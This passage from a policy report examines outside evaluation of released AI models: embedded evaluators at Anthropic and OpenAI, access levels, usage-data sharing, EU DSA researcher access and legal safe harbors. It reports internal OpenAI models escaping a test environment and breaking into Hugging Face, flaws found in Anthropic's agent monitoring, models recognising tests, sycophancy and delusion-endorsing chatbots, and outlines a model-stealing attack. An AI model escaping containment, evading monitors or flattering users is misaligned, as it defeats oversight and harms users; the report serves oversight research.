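The sample also reflects the frameworks' narrow scope. Casper and colleagues used them to decide what counts as a hazard, which left out most of the common harms that a broader review would study. The study doesn't show whether companies would respond faster to those harms, as OpenAI did when users complained about sycophancy, or feel even less obliged to respond.

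### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have recently offered evaluators much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

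A harder case followed in the summer, after OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the two groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

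In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions for making embedded evaluation credible.

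Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture that same month. On 15 October it added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. A Ukrainian news report by Syzov, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), gives more of the terms. The table compares the letter's conditions with what Anthropic has offered.

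| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators have no owner or other significant business in common with the company, and no pay that depends on findings | Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially |
| Several organizations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face and others in early talks |
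| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with direct contact with the board | METR publishes its results. Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while saying that other funding would be better |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do |

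The arrangement gives METR more editorial freedom than it had for its October review. Anthropic concedes that funding is the weaker part of the arrangement. Many of the letter's signatories work for organizations that could be hired as embedded evaluators, so they would benefit if the practice spread. However, the letter's conditions would make it harder for a developer to control evaluators.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the engagement.

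Legal scholars and commentators have raised similar doubts in the online journal *Just Security*. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. According to Just Security's summary, she argues that evaluators need independence, information, money and enough clout to enforce their decisions.

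Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But an evaluator without that power can still reveal that a company has broken a promise, which may matter to customers, investors and courts. METR is therefore a useful source of information but a poor substitute for a bank regulator, which is the comparison Amodei drew.

Expertise matters as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants skilled evaluators and repeatable tests alongside access. The six METR employees cannot cover every subject, however well they know alignment.

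For released models, the bigger limitation is that embedded evaluators mostly examine what happens inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them and the alignment of models. Assessing these would not show whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Evaluators could also study real-world harm, as the Forum's letter asks, but the letter lets companies withhold customers' sensitive data, which could include the conversations needed to study distress. The signatories recognize that embedding cannot meet every need and call it a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

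### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's October review shows what a skilled outsider can learn from a company's own evidence. Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

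Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In Shlegeris's terms, they analyzed evidence and generated no new facts. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

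If the low rating rests on good safeguards, they might also work for the next model, but if it rests on the model's limited ability, the reassurance won't last as models improve. Two readers who saw only the word "low" could therefore form very different expectations about future models.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People relying on the public report could not have known this, and they can't check the reviewers' impression because the examples remain secret. The reviewers had only the report, so they could not establish whether it was complete or whether its tests would give the same results if someone else ran them.

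METR had more access for a review of a different part of the report, published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data on how far its models were automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the equivalent section of the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

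These disagreements are some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. A skeptic could reply that METR agreed with the main conclusion both times in the autumn. Only a case where METR thought the risk was high, and said so, would show how the arrangement works when METR and Anthropic seriously disagree.

### The case for including outside reviewers

Government institutes and embedded evaluators already examine some released models, so anyone who argues for adding reviewers from outside government and the industry needs to show that these reviewers would contribute something extra. The argument for adding them has five premises.

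1. Released models may cause harms that the existing evaluators do not look for.
2. Some of the evidence or expertise needed to study these harms exists only outside those organizations.
3. Developers and governments sometimes have reasons not to study or publish an unwelcome result.
4. Outside reviewers can produce findings that are reliable enough to use.
5. Somebody can act on those findings.

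The first two premises have good support. OpenAI's tests failed to detect sycophancy, and it was a university that studied the tutor's effect on grades. Developers tend to give third parties a more limited role. The Frontier Model Forum describes third parties as helping to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator in that role has little reason to study a harm the developer has made no claims about.

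The interviews about bias and the reported instruction to CAISI support the third premise. Developers also publish embarrassing results, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth break-in. But the premise only requires that developers and governments sometimes stay silent, which seems safe to assume.

The fourth premise is true of only some of the work. The trials of sycophancy produced clear results, but the Maryland trial left a question that its data could not resolve. The fifth premise is the weakest if "somebody" means the developer, because Casper and colleagues found few public responses. But a school can drop a tutor, a doctor can warn patients and a court can hear a lawsuit without the developer's agreement.

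Together, the premises justify adding outside reviewers to look for harms in ordinary use, but not replacing government testers or embedded evaluators, whose access and specialist knowledge few outsiders could match.

### Objections to outside reviewers

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only send it questions failed. Most outside reviewers can also only send questions, so they are a poor choice for detecting hidden goals. Limited access matters less for research on users. To learn whether an AI tutor harms learning, a reviewer needs exam results and a comparison group, and the weights would add little.

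The quality of published evaluations varies because anyone can publish one. A badly designed evaluation can alarm people about a safe product or reassure them about a dangerous one. Peer review helps, but the model may have changed by the time the review is finished. Publishing the test questions and data lets critics respond sooner. For example, Bartanen could examine the figures from the Maryland trial and explain why the effect looked implausibly large.

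A charity that campaigns against chatbots has a motive to find harm. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, sees a related problem in specialist evaluation groups, because the media, founders and social media users respond well to alarming findings. He suggests that testing firms become ordinary businesses without a political mission, and that governments and civil society decide which tests to commission. This would separate testing from advocacy, but a firm that depends on fees has a motive to please whoever pays them.

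The researchers who study outside evaluation also have a stake in it. Casper and Anka Reuel, a lead author of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, both helped write *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which calls for more independent scrutiny. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but it would be useful for someone more skeptical of outside evaluation to repeat the work.

Universities may spend months rediscovering what a developer already knows. Some repetition is valuable, as with the rival analyses of the UK AISI incident, but it is wasteful when a dozen groups run similar tests on the most popular American model while nobody examines a less popular one. A public list of planned studies would help reviewers avoid duplicating work, and developers could help further by publishing more of their own results.

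A more fundamental objection is that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe, whereas evaluation organizations let companies continue until a third party can show that a particular system is dangerous. That is a reasonable case for stricter rules before release, but once millions of people are using a model, somebody still has to find out how it is affecting them. The essay's warning against treating tests as proof of safety is also fair. It notes that UK AISI itself says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

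### Matching tasks to reviewers

The following division of work is a proposal based on the evidence above. No law or industry standard requires it. It separates collecting facts from judging them because the organization with the best records often also has the most to lose from an unfavorable conclusion.

| Task | Who collects the facts | Who judges them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching a sudden change after an update | The developer, using complaints and usage data | The developer at first, then outside reviewers |
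| Testing for help with weapons or hacking | Government institutes and specialist firms | Government experts, with independent scientists who can see secret results |
| Looking for hidden goals or unsafe internal agents | The developer and embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, plus a second group that does not work inside the company |
| Studying delusions, dependence and self-harm | The developer, and universities working with volunteers | Clinicians and researchers with no ties to the developer |
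| Measuring effects on learning or work | Schools and employers | University researchers |
| Testing for discrimination | Universities and charities | The same groups, with regulators where the law applies |
| Measuring political slant | Outside reviewers with opposing views | The public, from published questions and answers |

In the first row, the developer makes the initial judgment because speed matters most in that case. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update within days, and waiting for a university's opinion would have exposed more people to it. Outsiders are more useful afterwards, when they can ask whether the explanation is right and whether the new tests would catch the problem if it recurred.

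Weapons-related tests of AI models need secrecy, but independent scientists could still check the government's reasoning in private. This would guard against officials exaggerating or downplaying a danger.

The table lists affected users mainly as a source of facts, but they should also help decide what to study. A support group may notice a pattern that no clinician has thought to measure, as happened with delusions that developed over long conversations.

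The evaluations in the row on delusions and dependence are the hardest to carry out. Clinicians can judge whether a reply was dangerous, but to learn how often such replies occur, they need a fair sample of conversations, and developers hold nearly all of those.

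## Access to models and usage data

An engineer testing whether a model can hack needs a version that doesn't refuse, while a clinician studying delusions needs the ordinary product with its safeguards and a representative sample of users' conversations with it. Developers control access to all of these, and outside testers have had far more success getting versions that don't refuse than getting what the clinician needs.

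### What a reviewer can learn at each level

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With "grey-box" access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings or train it further, and with "white-box" access, the evaluator can inspect nearly everything. The paper is about testing before release, so the first two rows of this table are additions to its scheme.

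| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary public use | The product, on the same terms as any customer | How the model treats users | What the model could do without safeguards; rare failures, because of usage limits |
| Research account | The same model, with higher limits or a discount | Less common failures | What the model could do without safeguards |
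| Fewer safeguards (black-box) | A version that doesn't refuse, or has its filters off | What the model can do, and how much the safeguards help | Abilities that the reviewer's prompts fail to bring out |
| Some internals (grey-box) | Probabilities behind each answer, and further training | The chance of very rare answers; abilities hidden by refusal training | Much of how the model reaches its answers |
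| All internals (white-box) | Every internal state, and full control over further training | Signs of deception that never appear in an answer | Effects on people |
| Documents | Records of training data, settings, tests and safeguards | Whether the company's claims match its records | Anything the company didn't record |

The probabilities in the fourth row let a reviewer calculate from a single run how often a model will give a particular answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the chance of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.3, the model will give that exact answer about 6 times in a million. Without access to the probabilities, a reviewer would have to sample millions of answers to estimate this.

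Researchers have used white-box methods to find harmful behavior in open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model by January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because models can recognize tests. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this access, but its reasoning is sound for alignment tests.

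One kind of access often can't replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days, a figure they take from the EU's code of practice, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

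The researchers combine these into three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access and basic documents, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail, for models with much greater capabilities. AL3 provides white-box access and full documents, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. The researchers think developers could provide AL2 today. They relied on public information, so some companies may already give evaluators more than the paper suggests.

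Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that even full access to a finished model comes too late for some problems, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

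### How much risk access adds

Developers worry that a reviewer could leak or misuse what they see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to gauge this danger in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. The report drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security problem. Below is a selection of the ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

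| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending questions and reading answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation results | – | Low | Medium | High |

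Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. They conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, and that questions and answers are among the least dangerous, despite the "High" rating in the first row. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every kind of access riskier.

The matrix is less useful for released models because it doesn't compare a reviewer with an ordinary customer. Anyone with an account can already try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a university's research account adds very little danger. Giving reviewers access to a model's internals carries a greater risk. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers can avoid a similar leak by keeping the weights on their own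 servers and letting reviewers run experiments there.

### What changes after release

The documents and model versions that Charnock and colleagues list would help with many studies of released models. But reviewers of a product in use also need some things that matter less before launch.

If a developer removes a model during a study, nobody can repeat the study or compare the old model with its replacement. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access makes it harder for developers to publish only their best results. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that most of the six developers it examined did not make it clear enough which version a researcher was using, or keep that version stable. Running old models takes computing power, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep them available for a fixed period, and only to researchers.

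**Notice of updates.** Reviewers need the date and a description of each change, including changes to the system instructions and filters as well as the weights. Dates also let researchers study the effects of updates. If users' conversations become more delusional in the week after an update, but not before it, the update is a plausible cause.

A researcher who tests a chatbot's model through the API may miss the app's instructions, its memory of past conversations and its protections for teenagers. Versions without safeguards differ even more from what people use. A study of users therefore needs test accounts that work like real ones. A developer that knows which accounts belong to reviewers could give those accounts a better-behaved model, so reviewers should repeat some tests through ordinary accounts and be protected from bans for doing so.

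### Three kinds of usage data

Even with complete access to a model, evaluators cannot see who uses it or what happens to those users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this missing information into three kinds.

| Kind of data | Example | Who usually has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integration and use of the model | How much of a model's traffic comes from banks or hospitals | The company that runs the model on its servers |
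| Use of an application | How often people ask a chatbot about medicines | The maker of the application |
| Impacts and incidents | An overdose, or a group of applicants who stop getting interviews | Hospitals, employers, researchers and the people affected |

They want governments to help link the three kinds of data. Suppose many employers screen job applications with products built on one model. Integration data would show that these products all depend on the same model, and application data would show what employers use it for. Someone would still need hiring records to find out whether the model screens out the same people at every employer.

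Different organizations may hold different parts of these records. For example, the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both companies handle the learner's messages, but only a school may know whether the learner's exam results improved. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no central record.

Some useful data would reveal little about individuals. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking how much models are used in each industry or region, and how often applications let them use tools. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, cite a British precedent, in which the Office for National Statistics regularly receives anonymized payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research.

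Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared no information about trends in usage. Since then, OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of distress, and Anthropic has published its study of disempowerment. But the companies chose the questions and definitions, and outsiders could not rerun the analysis on the same conversations.

### Counting conversations without reading them

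Developers can study conversations without having staff read them. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio for doing this.

1. The system takes a sample of conversations.
2. An AI model summarizes each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
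4. The system discards groups that come from too few people.
5. A model gives each remaining group a title and description, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
6. Another check removes descriptions that might identify someone.
7. Staff see the descriptions and the size of each group.

Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics were already known, and reported that Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can find common topics, but weaker evidence that it can find subtle harm.

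The fourth step protects privacy by hiding rare cases. If one conversation in 100,000 shows a new kind of harm, a sample of a million would contain about ten, and a system that discards groups of fewer than 25 people would never show them. Grouping also removes the link between one person's conversations in March and June, so researchers can't see whether that person got worse.

When a copy of a chatbot labels transcripts, it may miss the same delusions that the chatbot missed while talking to users. Reviewers could measure such errors by planting a few hundred invented conversations containing delusions among the real ones and counting how many the copy flags. They could also write their own questions for the developer to run on the transcripts, and receive only the totals.

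### Asking users to donate their conversations

People can also give researchers their conversations directly. A donor downloads a copy of their chat history, which European data protection law entitles them to request. In a careful study, software on the donor's device then selects the relevant conversations and removes names and addresses. The donor checks the result, deletes anything too private and sends the rest.

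Donated conversations give researchers detail that aggregated data leaves out. Researchers can follow one person over time, read what the chatbot wrote and, if the donor agrees, compare the conversations with questionnaires or medical records. They also don't need the developer's approval.

However, people who volunteer their transcripts are unusual. WildChat, for example, offered free use of ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and people who know that strangers will read a conversation may avoid the subjects that matter most. The participants in the study by Moore and colleagues believed a chatbot had harmed them. Donors may also have deleted their worst conversations, and the friends and relatives who appear in their logs never agreed to take part.

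Researchers can use aggregate counts to correct some of this bias. If relationships are the subject of 30% of donated conversations but 5% of all conversations, researchers can give each donated conversation about relationships a sixth of its weight. They can't correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how ill the donors were to begin with. Stein and colleagues recommend building more collections like WildChat in different sectors, and Harrington and Vermeulen want developers to support collecting such data.

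### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Some researchers want a legal right to data, because volunteers are unrepresentative and developers choose what to publish. The closest precedent is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, elections and mental well-being, or to judge whether a company's measures against these risks are adequate. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and publish their results free of charge. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including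 those at nonprofits, can access publicly accessible data without this vetting.

The national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, not the company itself, approves the researchers and sends the company the request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

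Researchers' access to data came slowly at first. Harrington and Vermeulen report that by February 2024 two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had asked Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot chatbot. The European Commission's detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025. That December, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

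By September 2026 AlgorithmWatch had vetted access and was using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. This is encouraging for other nonprofits, because Harrington and Vermeulen had worried that the law's definition of a research organization could exclude groups that also campaign. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk that month, calls Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

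On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" and gave it until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will therefore have to wait until 2027 to use Article 40 of the DSA to study ChatGPT.

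It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they will be able to study. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most people mainly chat with the model, which often doesn't search the web. The Commission has not said whether the chat function is covered separately. It designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, which suggests a narrow reading. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one.

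Private conversations are not public data, so Article 40(12) will be little help in studying them. If Article 40(4) covers only searches, researchers could get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but perhaps not on what it tells someone who believes they are being followed.

### An example: does a chatbot worsen delusions?

To find out whether a popular chatbot makes delusions worse, a university team would need to answer several questions, each requiring a different kind of access.

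The team could start with how the chatbot responds to delusional beliefs. This requires research accounts, the current and previous versions of the chatbot, and its normal instructions and memory. Replaying each of DelusionEval's 589 stretches of conversation ten times with 350 earlier messages would take about 410 million tokens, assuming 200 tokens per message. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost roughly $825. The long transcripts are harder to get because they remain private.

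Next, the team would want to know how often such conversations happen. Only the developer can supply a fair sample, so the team could write definitions with psychiatrists and have the developer apply them to its usage data with a system like Clio. Planted conversations would show how many cases the system misses. To find out how many it wrongly flags, clinicians would have to read some of the real flagged conversations, either with users' consent or in a secure room where nothing can be copied.

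Neither step would show whether the chatbot makes anyone ill. Donated logs could help if they include dates and the donors share their medical history. The team could check whether the chatbot endorsed a belief before or after the person became convinced of it, and whether symptoms changed after an update to the chatbot. The results would be suggestive, though someone whose illness is already worsening may use the chatbot more.

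The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers give a random half of a group of vulnerable users a more cautious version of the chatbot they already use. Giving them a version that researchers expect to harm them would be unethical. As an invented example, suppose the participants have had psychosis, and 30% of those using the ordinary chatbot relapse within a year, compared with 20% of those using the cautious one. By the usual formula, detecting this difference takes about 290 people per group, which is realistic, though a smaller effect would require many more. The developer would have to provide both versions and keep them unchanged for the year.

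Most of the team's evidence comes from conversations and medical records, which discussions of access levels usually leave out. The team never needs the weights or a model without safeguards. Internal states might still help explain why the chatbot agrees with false beliefs, and documents could show whether the developer had tested for this.

### Privacy, trade secrets, security and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing usage data. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a conversation can identify someone even without a name. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. This is a good reason to send raw conversations only to researchers outside government, with consent or in a secure setting, and to give officials only totals. Stein and Dunlop also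 mention monitoring only high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents. That would protect ordinary users' privacy, but it would leave out most of the conversations relevant to delusions.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Usage figures for each industry could show competitors where to find customers, but publishing the figures late or in broad ranges would reduce that risk. Detailed training records could help competitors copy a model, a risk that confidentiality agreements would reduce. However, Stein and colleagues note that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring, business interests have come into conflict with public safety.

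Security objections are strongest for access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. Hurel and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, session logs and security checks on staff. These precautions should match the danger, since a psychologist studying loneliness through ordinary accounts doesn't need the same clearance as someone examining weights.

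Access also takes money and staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. The developer could build one secure system for sharing usage data with many research teams. Small universities would still need help to pay for computing. Harrington and Vermeulen found that some developers already offered discounts, but developers control these programs and can favor research that suits them. They propose that an independent body select the research, as regulators do under Article 40.

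A reviewer can have all the access they asked for and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access AI companies have promised. METR and Redwood could not query the model they were investigating, even from inside OpenAI. DelusionEval came from donated logs.

Reviewers can make access more useful by writing down their question and method before they see the data and drawing the sample themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, which others could then check. Reviewers also have reason to test whether the records are complete, since Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four break-ins.

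## Legal protection for reviewers and the reporting of flaws

Most outside reviewers test a released model through an ordinary account, without asking the developer first. The developer can close the account and in some circumstances could sue. A reviewer who finds a fault also has to work out whom to tell and when it is safe to publish.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

The most likely penalty for reviewers is a ban. Testing safeguards requires trying to get around them or to make a model produce hateful or dangerous content, and developers' terms of service forbid both. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or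 explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. He had to pay for new accounts, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

A ban can also end a researcher's other work with the same model, so some researchers may choose safer subjects. Their number is hard to estimate. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations among researchers who had gone ahead, which left out anyone too worried to start.

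Lawsuits are a more remote danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have, and companies have used it against security researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument in its own defense, but a university lawyer might still advise researchers to be cautious.

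Both laws also carry criminal penalties. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the computer-misuse law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and many harms from chatbots have little to do with security. Measuring how often a chatbot encourages self-harm probably isn't security research, even though that flaw could hurt more people than a security flaw that lets someone trick the chatbot into revealing another user's messages. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued at a 2024 workshop that the law should explicitly protect research on bias and harmful output, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

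Researchers tried to get some of this protection through copyright law. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to section 1201. In 2024 it renewed the exemption for good-faith security research without opposition (Federal Register, 2024). But it refused a new exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

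If section 1201 isn't what obstructs researchers' work, as she reasoned, a company may find it harder to use that section against them. Even if granted, the exemption would not have restored a closed account. For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out ten classes of proposed exemptions, with comments due by March 2027. Any that are granted will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

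### Safe harbor, then and now

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat the research as authorized, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and not sue under the two laws above. If someone else sued, the company would state publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, let researchers appeal any penalties, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

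How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A company with this power could withdraw protection from a researcher whose results it disliked. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its policy to cover "academic model safety research", although the limits remained unclear.

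The newest standard terms come from HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that let researchers report flaws to other companies. The table compares these terms with older protections.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges over good-faith security research | Private lawsuits, account bans and probably most research on other harms |
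| Copyright exemption, renewed in 2024 | Getting around technical locks to test security | Account bans, and claims under other laws |
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as widened in 2024 | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Activities whose status is unclear |
| HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, 2026 | Legal action by companies that adopt it, and some of their terms of service | Systems those companies don't own or control |

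HackerOne's terms go further than most because they cover AI research beyond traditional security, and adopters agree to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes most existing laws and company policies as limited to security. But HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt the terms, and the company named no adopters when it announced them.

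Because the safe harbor covers only systems that the adopter controls, it could leave part of a researcher's study unprotected. Suppose a university tests an AI tutor whose maker has adopted the safe harbor, while the developer of the underlying model has not. The tutor's maker can't waive the developer's terms or promise that the developer won't sue. A law could protect the whole study, but until there is one, the university would need permission from both companies.

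### From a finding to a repair

Researchers who find a flaw need to describe it well enough for someone else to fix it. For example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered secret information about OpenAI's models through the public API.

The attack used the last layer of a language model, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, because the model computes all of them from the same 1,024 numbers. An attacker can find the length of the list by collecting the scores for a few thousand prompts and counting the independent ways in which they vary. Further algebra recovers much of the last layer's weights. The API didn't provide every score, but it let users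 raise the scores of chosen tokens, which an attacker could use to work out the rest.

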